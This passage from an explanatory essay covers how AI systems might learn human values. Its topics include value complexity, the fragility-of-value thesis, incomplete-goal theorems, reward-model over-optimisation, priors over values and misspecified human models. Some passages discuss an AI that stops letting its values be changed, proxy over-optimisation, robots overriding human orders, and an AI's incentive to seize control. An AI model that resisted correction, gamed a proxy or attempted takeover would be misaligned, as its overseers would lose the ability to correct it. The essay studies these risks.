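K(adult values) ≤ K(endowment) + K(experience) + a constant,

where the endowment includes both the innate rewards and the learning process. The second term can be far larger than the first.

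The source of the experience matters. The program AlphaZero develops intricate judgments about chess positions, but it learns them by playing against itself, so the rules, the learning method and a starting number for its random choices are enough to reproduce it. This makes it simple in the technical sense, like the Go programs mentioned earlier. A child's experience comes mostly from other people and places, and nobody could recover it from the child's genes.

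Language gives some idea of how much information people learn. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimate that an average English-speaking adult has learned about 12.5 million bits about the language, or nearly 2,000 bits a day for 18 years. Most of it concerns the meanings of words. This information cannot come from the genome, since a child born in Seoul and brought up in Lyon will speak French. The estimate does not measure values, but the words include "cruel", "polite" and "unfair", and learning how people use them is part of learning what those people care about.

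### What varies and what recurs

Values seem to differ between societies, as we would expect if experience adds so much to them. Some values also seem to appear nearly everywhere, which is what we would expect if people's innate endowment matters too.

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including helping relatives, returning favours, being brave and respecting other people's possessions. Of the 962 judgments they found, 961 treated the behaviour as good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft as a show of dominance. The agreement is strong, but the researchers chose the seven behaviours because their theory predicted that people would approve of them. Knowing that people praise loyalty both to relatives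 and to the group also does not tell us which they choose when the two conflict.

Surveys also show some agreement about priorities. *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared how people rated various values as guiding principles in their lives, using samples of schoolteachers from 56 nations, students from 54, and representative or nearly representative samples from 13. Care for people close to them, independence and concern for everyone's welfare typically ranked near the top, and power near the bottom. However, people may value power more at work than they report on a questionnaire.

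Behaviour differs more. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports results from the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The average offer ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village. Societies that relied more on markets, or on cooperation beyond the family, tended to make higher offers. People in all these places had some idea of an acceptable share, but they differed greatly about its size.

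Cultures could agree on a value that isn't innate, because any group that lives together has to deal with theft and broken promises, and could learn similar rules from similar problems. Curry and colleagues describe morality as a mixture of biological and cultural solutions. The evidence is therefore consistent with an innate endowment that makes some values easy to acquire and leaves their details to each culture, but it can't show how large that endowment is.

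### Whether a copy of the process would be enough

Bostrom considered building an AI that acquires values the way people seem to, an approach he called associative value accretion. As *Superintelligence 20* summarises it, the AI would start with some machinery for forming suitable new values as it interacted with its surroundings.

Optimists can argue from the human case that the capacity to acquire values matters more than a detailed specification of them. People who care about fairness started with at most about 62 megabytes of functional genome and a childhood. Designers might therefore not need to describe fairness, only to provide a compact set of rewards, a capable learner and suitable experience, some of which language models already get from human text. If the rewards act through only a few channels, values may also vary along fewer dimensions than they appear to, which would reduce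 the number of examples a learner needs. The process also works under varied conditions, since nearly all children come to care about somebody, whether they grow up in deserts or cities, with or without siblings.

Even a small innate endowment can be very specific. Zador notes that evolution selected the rules for wiring brains over hundreds of millions of years and quadrillions of individuals. Closely related species of deer mice dig different burrows, and young mice reared by a foster mother of another species still dig like their biological parents. A family dog may hear the same stories as the children, but it does not form a view on lying.

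The dog is weaker evidence than it looks, because it also lacks a human capacity to learn. Byrnes gives a better example, high-functioning sociopaths, who can understand honour and justice well enough to answer questions about them but are not motivated by them. They have human intelligence and usually a human upbringing, but their social drives seem to differ. This suggests that a learner can be close to the human design and still miss something important.

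An experiment with artificial networks shows that compressing an endowment does not by itself make it general. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, trained a small "genome" network to generate the connections of a network 322 times its size. The larger network recognised 94% of handwritten digits before any training, compared with 10% for a random one. When they gave it pictures of clothes, it had no head start and learned slightly more slowly than a random one. In a later test with a deeper network and colour photographs, the early layers helped with a new task, but the last layers made learning worse.

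Nobody knows how many other innate endowments would lead to values people could accept, and the number can't be inferred from the length of the human one. If many sets of rewards would work, a rough imitation of the human set might be good enough, but if very few would, designers would have to copy circuits that neuroscientists have barely begun to map. Human beings provide little evidence about which is true because they all have nearly the same genome.

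An AI that copied the way people acquire values would also have to tolerate having its values changed. Bostrom suggested that one reason people do not try to switch off the process that changes their values is that they are not well described as maximising a utility function. An AI that fits that description better might acquire a few values and then decide to stop acquiring more.

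## What is lost when the values are slightly wrong

An AI that learned values from examples, or acquired them the way children do, would probably end up with values slightly different from anyone's. According to the fragility of value thesis, even slight differences would lead to a significant loss. If so, programmers could not safely teach a machine only the most important values and ignore how complicated the rest are.

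### Leaving out one value

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claims that a future not shaped by detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". He imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. A mind that cares about feelings but not about what they refer to enjoys the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends, even though the discoveries and friends don't exist. A mind that sees no value in conscious experience makes real discoveries, but no conscious being enjoys them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this last case is possible.

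Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored, because trying new things is useful only up to a point. Someone who has just moved to a town and wants only the best dinner should try several restaurants, then eat at the best one every night. Most possible maximisers would likewise explore the universe for the best option and then repeat it. People want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, which he thinks is an accident of how humans evolved.

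Yudkowsky would welcome a civilisation of strange beings with pleasures he cannot imagine, but he thinks such a civilisation would exist only if something that valued it worked to create it. He also concedes that some values could be lost without ruining the future, but he claims there is more than one value whose loss would ruin it.

In Arbital's example of values that take 1,000 bytes to specify, an AI with only 950 of those bytes might produce 0% of the possible value instead of 95%, perhaps because the missing part was the requirement that somebody be conscious. The loss depends heavily on which bytes are missing, just as leaving the baking step out of a cake recipe does more damage than leaving out the icing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith cites Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific sorts of slight difference. Each one removes an entire value, so they don't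 show what would happen if an AI cared a little too much about friendship.

### Two goods and one budget

Suppose people care about two goods, a and b, and have 10 units of resources to divide between them. An AI whose goal includes only a spends all 10 units on a. Whether omitting b is disastrous depends on how the two goods combine in people's true utility function.

If true utility is √a + √b, the best division is 5 and 5, which scores 2√5, or about 4.47. The AI's choice scores √10, or about 3.16, which is 71% of the best possible score. If true utility is √(ab), the best division scores 5 and the AI's choice scores 0. If true utility is log a + log b, the score falls without limit as b approaches zero.

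| Units of a and b | √a + √b | √(ab) | log a + log b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 4.47 | 5.00 | 3.22 |
| 9 and 1 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 and 0.1 | 3.46 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 and 0.01 | 3.26 | 0.32 | −2.30 |
| 10 and 0 | 3.16 | 0 | no lower limit |

A weak AI that got only as far as 9 and 1 would keep 89% of the best square-root sum and 60% of the best product. The last unit causes most of the remaining damage to the product.

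The product and the logarithms rank every division in the same order, because log a + log b is twice the logarithm of √(ab), but they imply different attitudes to risk. Someone whose utility is √(ab) might accept a small chance of losing b entirely in return for a large enough gain, while someone whose utility is log a + log b would not accept that chance for any gain.

The contrast grows with the number of goods. Suppose there are eighteen, the number of groups on Frankena's list, and the AI's goal leaves out one. If utility is the sum of the square roots of their amounts, the AI achieves √(17/18), or about 97%, of the best possible value. If utility is the product of their amounts, it achieves none. Human values may well be a mixture of the two. Most people would give up some adventure for more friendship, but no amount of anything else seems to make up for nobody being conscious.

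Getting the weights wrong loses much less value than leaving a good out. If people care equally about a and b, but the AI puts 60% of the weight on a and 40% on b, it still achieves about 98% of the maximum value, whether the true function is the square-root sum or the product. This supports Grace's objection, at least for errors in the weights.

### When an incomplete goal is certain to do harm

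Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about goals that omit some of what people value. They describe the world by L attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all keep growing, and each has a minimum value. The AI maximizes a goal that increases with some of the attributes and omits the others.

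If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the goal will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the AI could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that its goal includes. This is why b ends up at zero in the example above.

Reaching the floor isn't always terrible, so their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is. Choose any level of utility u, however low. The AI is certain to bring people down to u or below if two things are true:

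1. The states that are both possible and at least as good as u form a compact set, which roughly means that any change to the world, taken far enough, becomes either impossible or bad.
2. At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor, so that things get bad enough before the attribute reaches it.

The first condition, applied to every u, is also necessary for the guarantee to cover every incomplete goal. It holds, for example, when utilities and resource costs both add up, each extra unit of an attribute costs at least some minimum, and the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. Additive values alone therefore give no protection. In the square-root example, the AI keeps 71% only because b cannot go below zero. If b were people's health, which can get much worse than just not good, the loss could be far greater.

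Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only revenue and engagement in its goal. True utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The system starts from a ranking with high diversity and well-being. Utility rises at first, levels off, and then falls until the system has done more harm than good. The same happens with any other pair of attributes. The size of the loss again depends on how low the attributes can go. If none could go below zero, a goal that weighted revenue and engagement equally would end with a utility of 14.1 out of a possible 20, again 71%.

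An AI that kept the omitted attributes exactly as they were would avoid the problem, because every gain in its goal would then be a real gain. Suppose it started with 2 units each of a and b and left b alone. It would raise a to 8, reaching 95% of the best square-root sum and 80% of the best product. But to do this reliably, it would need either a full list of what people care about, which its designers could not provide, or some general way of changing the world very little. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do better by revising the goal as they go, if the AI lets them.

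### Why a small error everywhere is harmless

Not every imperfect goal is incomplete in this way. Let U be people's true utility and V the AI's goal, and suppose that V is never wrong by more than ε for any possible outcome. Let x be the best outcome according to U, and y the outcome the AI chooses because it has the highest V. Then

U(y) ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ U(x) − 2ε.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because the AI prefers y to x. The AI therefore loses at most 2ε. If people score outcomes from 0 to 100 and the AI's scores are never off by more than 3 points, the AI's choice is within 6 points of the best outcome, however powerful the AI is and however complex human values are.

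This is consistent with Arbital's example, in which a small error in the length of a definition can produce an enormous error in the score of a particular outcome. An AI that had never learned that consciousness matters might give 98 points to a universe of unconscious machines that people would score at zero.

By the same reasoning, the only errors that matter are how much V underrates x and how much it overrates y. For example, if true utility is log a + log b, the goal log a + log(b + 0.01) is infinitely wrong when b is zero. But an AI using that goal to divide 10 units between a and b would choose 5.005 of a and 4.995 of b, which is almost optimal.

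An AI that searches for the highest-scoring outcome, rather than choosing one at random, will tend to find outcomes that its goal overrates, and the wider it searches, the stranger those outcomes can be. People can test a goal on familiar cases and correct it until the errors there are small, but this doesn't limit its errors about outcomes nobody has thought of. How a learner comes to make such errors depends largely on its prior.

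Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target. Carlsmith describes a version called extremal Goodhart as the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility. A slightly wrong utility function gives high scores to much the same ordinary outcomes as the true one, but across all physically possible outcomes, the two functions' scores may no longer be correlated. The outcome that scores highest on the wrong function would then be, on average, no better than a random arrangement of matter, which most people would consider worthless. Carlsmith doesn't think the argument is airtight, because it needs a fuller account of when and why the scores stop being correlated.

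Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) gives a partial account of what is lost when values are slightly wrong. The main theories of well-being hold that it consists of pleasure, of getting what one wants, or of several goods, such as knowledge and friendship as well as pleasure. These theories mostly support the same ways of helping people today, since money, education and health are useful on any of them. This is partly because nobody can yet create beings whose lives go well on one theory but badly on the others. A civilisation able to design new kinds of minds could do so, for example by creating beings in permanent bliss who know nothing and have no friends.

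### Measurements on learned rewards

Researchers have measured a mild version of this problem in language models. Developers often train a reward model, a proxy for human judgment that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the point at which raising the proxy score lowers the true score.

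Gao and colleagues (2023) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so that they could always measure the true score. They measured how far training had moved the language model from its starting point by the KL divergence, K, which compares the probabilities the two versions give to possible answers. As K grew, the gold score first rose in proportion to √K, so doubling the early gain took four times the divergence. The score then fell as K grew further. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall when they trained language models directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

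These results show that over-optimisation is real and can begin long before superintelligence. They are weaker evidence for fragility, because a score can fall without the result becoming worthless, and moderate optimisation of an imperfect proxy did help. The gold model was also only a model, not a person. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find an explicit law for its effect. Such a law would help determine how accurate a proxy must be to withstand a given amount of optimisation.

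### How different, and how strongly optimised

In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith (2024) separates fragility from the question of whether people whose values differ slightly now would still differ after thinking carefully about them. He doubts that they always would, and expects many small variations on a single person to end up with the same values. He also wouldn't be surprised if the ideal futures of various other humans were pretty great by his own standards.

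The second of these guesses matters because the extremal Goodhart argument applies to people as well as machines. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith notes that some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with life inside an experience machine. If *Value is Fragile* is right, giving these friends control of the future would be about as bad as giving it to a paperclip maximiser. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that people could not trust even their own future selves, whose values might change slightly after reading a book or falling in love. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, but uses it to show how much depends on the premises. The comparison makes it hard to believe that every small difference in values is fatal, though it can't prove that an AI's errors would be harmless, since an AI might differ from people far more than they differ from each other.

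The familiar paperclip example can make fragility seem more obvious than it is, because wanting paperclips is not a slight variation on human values. Even a half-hearted effort to make paperclips produces little that people value. Carlsmith suggests imagining an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd ideas of what those words mean. In everyday work it might behave almost exactly like an AI with the right ideas. It would take an unknown amount of extreme optimisation to make their behaviour clearly different.

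A powerful AI might also not optimise as hard as the standard argument assumes. That argument treats the AI as maximising a utility function over the whole future, with more resources always being better, which Carlsmith considers a substantial assumption. An AI could instead care about finishing today's task, or refuse to do certain things whatever the consequences, and it is not clear how fragility would apply to such values.

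For some pairs of values, the fragility claim is false. An agent that wants at least one paperclip to exist would be satisfied with a universe run by a paperclip maximiser, though the maximiser would not be satisfied with a universe run by that agent. Someone whose only concern is to prevent suffering would also have little objection to a universe of paperclips.

### Cheap values, kindness and shared power

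An AI might also care a little about how things go according to other people's values. Carlsmith calls this "niceness", and it can be enough if those values need few resources to satisfy. Suppose an AI scores the future by the share of all resources it turns into paperclips, plus w times the fraction of human value that people achieve. If people can achieve 90% of what they want with a millionth of the resources, helping them lowers the AI's score by 0.000001 and raises it by 0.9w, so the AI will help whenever w is more than about 0.0000011. If people instead want galaxies, and the value they achieve grows in direct proportion to their resources, helping them raises the score only when w is greater than 1.

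The AI would also need an accurate idea of what others want, and it would have to care enough about being kind to act on it despite its other priorities. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who would like to be nice to every ant but never does anything about it.

A future shared among many agents is not obviously safer than one run by a single agent, though many people feel it would be. If one AI would fill the universe with paperclips, several AIs might fill it with a mix of things that people don't value either. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett notes that the rest of humanity is billions of times more powerful than a selfish individual and does not share that person's goals, yet laws and moral norms usually leave the individual some freedom and property. This is a good reason to want a share of power, but it does not show that a future would be good for people whose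 values had no share at all, which is the case Carlsmith was asking about.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, suggests that societies of many agents reward helpful behaviour and penalise its absence, and that varied viewpoints make it less likely that everyone will overlook something important. On this view, value is only "kind of fragile", and several agents provide more chances to get it right. That seems plausible as long as the agents need each other's cooperation.

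Fragility could also affect whether an AI tries to take over. If human and machine values are fragile relative to each other, a future run by people would be almost worthless to the AI, so it would have more to gain from a risky attempt to seize control. If taking over were extremely easy, however, an AI would hardly need that incentive. It might take over for the last 1% even if it could get 99% of what it wanted from a future run by people. Carlsmith therefore thinks fragility does more to explain why a takeover would be bad than why one would happen.

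### How narrow the target is

Forethought, a research organisation, asks what fraction of the futures humanity might reach would be at least half as good as the best it could realistically achieve. It imagines a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war and very little suffering, and argues that even this might miss most of the possible value. For example, the citizens might own conscious digital beings as property, or ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural.

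In the essay's model, the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With five factors, the average future is worth only about 0.03, although the factors average 0.5. The best one in a thousand is worth about 0.48, and only around 1.6% of futures are at least half as good as that. If value were the average of the five factors instead, about 69% of futures would be at least half as good as the best one in a thousand.

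Forethought also argues that most plausible moral views are hard to satisfy. There are 20 billion galaxies within reach, so if value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what is possible. Views that cap the value of good things may still be hard to satisfy if they count bad things separately. Across 10²² stars, one star system's worth of bad things could then remove more than half of the value.

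This is a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's, because a tiny fraction of an astronomical amount can still be wonderful. Forethought measures value by gambles, so a future is less than half as good as the best if a 50–50 chance of the best or extinction is preferable to it. Forethought concedes that this makes its conclusion less intuitive. Someone who accepted the conclusion should prefer a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem marvellous. Anyone who would refuse that gamble has a reason to doubt that the target is so narrow.

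A narrow target is also not always hard to hit. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but engineers build aeroplanes every day. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) suggests that people with different values could trade. Those who want a common-sense utopia could have the Milky Way, while total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, could have the other galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Trade may work less well between people whose values are similar. Two groups that each want to devote the universe to worshipping a different god have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

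Trade also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless people who do care hand over resources, and carrying out even a few of these threats could destroy much of the value of the future. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, had estimated that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of the arguments about trade and agreement, then settled on 5% to 10% after further analysis.

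## What a prior has to contain

An AI that has learned people's values from familiar cases still has to infer what they would want in unfamiliar ones, and its prior largely determines the answer. A learner that updates by Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight of each candidate set of values by its likelihood, the probability of the data if people held those values.

Suppose a household robot assigns a 20% chance that its owner values privacy and an 80% chance that she doesn't care about it. It expects her to close her bedroom door on 90% of evenings if she values privacy and on 30% if she doesn't. After one closed door, the two possibilities have weights of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the chance that she values privacy rises to 0.18/0.42, or 43%. A second closed door raises it to 69%.

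The robot's designers had to make assumptions about what people are likely to value and about how people with given values behave, and either set of assumptions can be wrong. The prior over values has to be expressive, meaning it gives the true values some weight, and informative, meaning it gives them enough weight for the robot to learn them. It is easy to make a prior expressive by including every possible set of values, but that alone does very little to help the robot learn the true ones.

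### Giving every rule the same weight

Suppose a learner has to judge three acts: reading a sister's diary, opening a flatmate's letter and reading a colleague's email. Each could be wrong or fine, so there are 2³ = 8 possible rules. The last three columns of the table show three priors over these rules.

| Diary | Letter | Email | Equal weights | Consistent rules favoured | Email reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
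| wrong | wrong | wrong | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| wrong | wrong | fine | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| wrong | fine | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| wrong | fine | fine | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| fine | wrong | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| fine | wrong | fine | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| fine | fine | wrong | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| fine | fine | fine | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/12 |

Someone now tells the learner that reading the diary and opening the letter are both wrong. Only the top two rows fit those answers. With equal weights, the two rows are still equally likely, so the learner thinks there is a 50% chance that reading the email is wrong, as it did at the start. With twenty acts there would be 1,048,576 rules, and after nineteen answers the learner would still be at 50% on the twentieth. Although its prior includes every possible rule, the learner learns nothing from the answers about cases it hasn't seen.

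Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, traces this observation to George Boole in 1854 and notes that it is also the main idea behind a "no free lunch" theorem in machine learning, under which all learning algorithms have the same expected accuracy if every possibility is equally likely. Yudkowsky, in *Inductive prior*, gives the example of a learner that considers all sequences of coin flips equally probable. After thirty heads in a row, it still gives heads a probability of one half on the next flip. A learner that used Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), would give it 31/32. The LessWrong post *Inductive Bias* concludes more generally that "all induction takes place through inductive bias".

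The second prior in the table has such a bias. It gives a quarter of the weight to each possible number of wrong acts, from none to three, and divides each quarter equally among the rules with that number of wrong acts. After the same two answers, the chance that reading the email is wrong is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12), or 75%.

The third prior is built in the same way, except that it swaps "wrong" and "fine" for the email. The same two answers now lower the chance that reading the email is wrong to 25%. Neth makes this point about emeralds, using the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and observed first, or blue and observed second. If a learner expects emeralds to be alike in being grue, then seeing a green one first will lead it to expect a blue one next. Such a prior obeys all the laws of probability. We reject it, and the reversed email prior, because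 of what we know about emeralds and people.

A prior can also make one kind of pattern easy to learn and another hard. The second prior in the table depends only on how many acts are wrong, not on which ones. Suppose someone thinks it is fine to be blunt with friends but wrong with strangers, and a learner with this prior asks about friends and strangers alternately. The learner will keep giving each answer a probability of about one half, however long the pattern lasts.

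### How many answers it takes

Suppose the true values take 1,000 bytes to specify and the learner halves a candidate's prior weight for each extra bit. The true values then have a prior weight of about 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰. A reliable yes/no answer can at best double that weight, by ruling out candidates that hold half the total weight, so the learner needs about 8,000 answers to identify the true values.

People sometimes give the wrong answer. Suppose they do so 10% of the time, and the learner always asks a question on which its candidates are evenly divided. It then assigns each answer a probability of 0.5, while the true candidate assigns 0.9 to the correct answer and 0.1 to the wrong one. Each correct answer multiplies the true candidate's weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Ten typical answers, nine of them correct, multiply it by 1.8⁹ × 0.2, or about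 40, which is 5.3 doublings. Each answer therefore provides at most 0.53 bits on average, and the learner needs about 15,000 answers. If the true candidate had started with a weight of 2⁻³⁰, about 57 would have been enough.

A person answering one question a minute could get through the larger number in about 250 hours. If human values fitted into 1,000 bytes, the amount of information in them would not by itself make them hard to learn.

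But the calculation is optimistic in two ways. First, it assumes that every question divides the candidates evenly, and most don't. Asking whether it is wrong to torture people for fun teaches a learner almost nothing, because nearly every serious candidate implies the same answer. Second, it leaves out the work of finding the best questions, which would mean comparing an astronomical number of candidates.

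A weight of 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰ is also far more than a uniform prior would give. If acts differed in just thirty yes/no respects, there would be about a billion (2³⁰) possible acts, and a uniform prior would give each rule a weight of about 2 to the power of minus one billion. The learner would have to be told the verdict on every act separately. A prior under which 15,000 answers are enough already makes the strong assumption that human values are much simpler than a random list of verdicts.

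A detailed model of human life could supply most of the 7,970 bits that separate the two priors if K(values|w) is small.

Making an informative prior more expressive can take surprisingly little of its weight. Designers who are fairly sure of a narrow theory of human values could put 99% of the weight on it and spread the other 1% over all the 1,000-byte specifications. If the theory turned out to be wrong, the true values would have a hundredth of the weight they would have had without it. The AI would then need 6.6 more bits of information to learn them, or about 13 extra answers on top of 15,000.

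In practice, computation is the greater difficulty. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans write in a post on the Alignment Forum that most work on it only approximates the Bayesian calculation, because priors are hard to specify and the learner has to work out, for each candidate reward, how someone pursuing it would act.

### Examples that nobody chose

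Learners often can't choose their examples. An Occam bound, a result from computer science, gives a number of examples that is enough for a learner whose rule fits all of them.

Call a rule bad if it gives the wrong verdict in more than a fraction ε of cases. The probability that a bad rule fits m independent examples is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most 2ᴷ rules with descriptions of K bits, so the chance that even one bad rule fits all the examples is less than 2ᴷ × e^(−εm). To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

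m ≥ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, this comes to about 555,000 examples when K is 8,000 and about 2,400 when K is 30. These numbers are much larger than the earlier ones because the examples are random. A rule that is wrong in 1% of cases will usually agree with dozens of random examples, whereas a well-chosen question could reveal the error at once. The formula gives a number of examples sufficient for the guarantee, so a learner may need fewer. It also assumes that the examples contain no mistakes.

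The guarantee covers only cases drawn the same way as the examples. If Yudkowsky's tiny smiley faces never appear among the examples, a rule that values them can have an error rate of zero by this measure. This matters more for values than for many other things people teach machines, because an AI that acts on its rule can bring about cases that nobody would have met otherwise.

### When the true values are missing

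If the prior gives the true values no weight, more data cannot help the learner find them. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulated a simple case. A person cared about ten features of an action to different degrees and repeatedly ordered a robot to take one of ten possible actions, sometimes ordering the wrong one. The robot used the orders to estimate how much each feature mattered, then took whichever action scored highest, even if the person had ordered something else.

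When the robot considered the right features, it eventually did better than one that simply obeyed, because it could correct the person's mistakes. With extra, irrelevant features, it still ended up with the greatest possible advantage over the obedient robot. But when features were missing, it could do worse than if it had obeyed every order. Milli and colleagues conclude that it is far better to include too many features than too few.

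One of their examples shows why a missing feature does so much harm. A robot that knows about two features must choose among three actions that score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on them. The person orders the middle one. No weights on the two features can make it the single best action. If the weights add up to more than zero, (1, 1) is better, and if they add up to less, (−1, −1) is better. The person may have a good reason that involves a third feature, but the robot can only treat the order as a mistake.

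Orders like this can also reveal that a robot is missing features. If a robot chooses the weights that best explain the first order it receives, it should nearly always agree with that order, as long as some set of weights could justify it. If robots often disagree with their first orders, they are probably missing features. Milli and colleagues tested a robot that obeyed its first ten orders while it made this check, and kept obeying if the check failed. It did better than an unchecked robot when features were missing and just as well when they weren't. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), a robot treats low confidence in its own explanations as a sign that it lacks a feature, and a person then teaches it that feature directly.

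These checks work when the missing value affects what people do in front of the robot, so they miss values that nobody has had occasion to act on. For example, people rarely show by their behaviour that they want the future to contain conscious beings, because so far they have not had to choose whether it will.

Some newer methods also start with a list of values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is given names for the values that matter in a particular setting. The system learns from demonstrations and comparisons what each value means there and how much weight each person gives it. The paper tests it on simulated firefighters and on drivers choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based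 Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method for whole groups, which assumes that people nearly agree on what the values mean but differ in how they rank them.

Both methods have very informative priors, since they reduce a person's values to a weighted sum over a short list. That makes sense for choosing a route. For anything as broad as human values, the designers still have to list what people care about, which is the task that made learning seem necessary.

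### A wrong model of the person

The robot in the bedroom example would make a different sort of mistake if its owner closed the door only to keep out a draught. Its prior might be sensible, but its assumption about why people close doors would be wrong. Steinhardt and Evans describe several mistakes like this. Someone walks to a café that turns out to have closed, and a system that assumes people know everything relevant infers that they wanted a walk. Someone else keeps forgetting their password, and the system infers that they enjoy resetting it.

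Their most detailed example is Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last day. A fully rational person who wanted to write it would start at once, so a system that assumes Alice is rational apart from some random noise is very confident after six days that she doesn't care about the paper. When she finally writes it, the system attributes most of her behaviour to noise and returns to roughly its original estimate of how much she cares. A system that allows for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the present can explain the delay as procrastination, so it never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

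Steinhardt and Evans also imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that thinks the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time. One that understands the goal but makes small mistakes about the plan may predict less accurately. The 1% error rate used above is therefore not good enough here, because the one day the simple theory gets wrong is the day that shows what the person wanted.

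They consider the objection that somebody working towards a goal behaves differently in detail from somebody who enjoys the work, so the correct theory should eventually predict better. That seems right if the system observes enough detail, and more so if it sees what happens on day 101. They answer that simpler models have sometimes beaten ones that seemed to capture the underlying mechanism. Their example was language modelling, where models that treated a sentence as a plain sequence of words had done better than models built around grammar.

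Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters how much damage a small error does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one alarming result and one reassuring one. The alarming result applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any model of a person and any set of observed actions, there could be a real person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and is likely to take those actions, but whose preferences the system would get badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

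The proof relies on an unusual hypothetical person whose behaviour departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data. The reassuring result excludes such people by requiring log-concavity, which roughly means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads them to switch to vanilla. When both the real person and the model meet this condition, the expected squared error in the inferred preferences is at most a constant times the average error in the model.

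Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player guides a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A system that modeled them as near-perfect pilots would incorrectly infer where they were trying to land. The system's estimate improved steadily as the researchers made its model of the players more accurate. This is encouraging, although the system had to infer only one number, the position of the pad.

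Some errors may be harder to tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports mathematical results about systems that assume people usually, but not always, choose the better action. Such a system can be wrong about how often people choose the worse action and still rank every course of action correctly. But if it is wrong by any amount about how much people discount the future, or about how their actions affect the world, it may not identify the best course of action. Restricting the possible rewards in advance, or giving the learner a different inductive bias, hardly changes these results. So a rich prior about values would not make up for a wrong model of how people act on them.

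This analysis counts an inferred reward as either equivalent to the true one or not, so it can't distinguish a slight error from a disastrous one. Hong and colleagues found that, under their conditions, a small error about discounting causes only a limited error in the inferred reward, though the limit is looser the further ahead people plan. The two findings are compatible, because a system that is slightly wrong about people's patience may get their values slightly wrong. The consequences depend on the environment in which the system uses those values. Hong and colleagues give no guarantee for unfamiliar environments, because some would greatly amplify a small difference between the inferred and true rewards.

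### Whether values must have few dimensions

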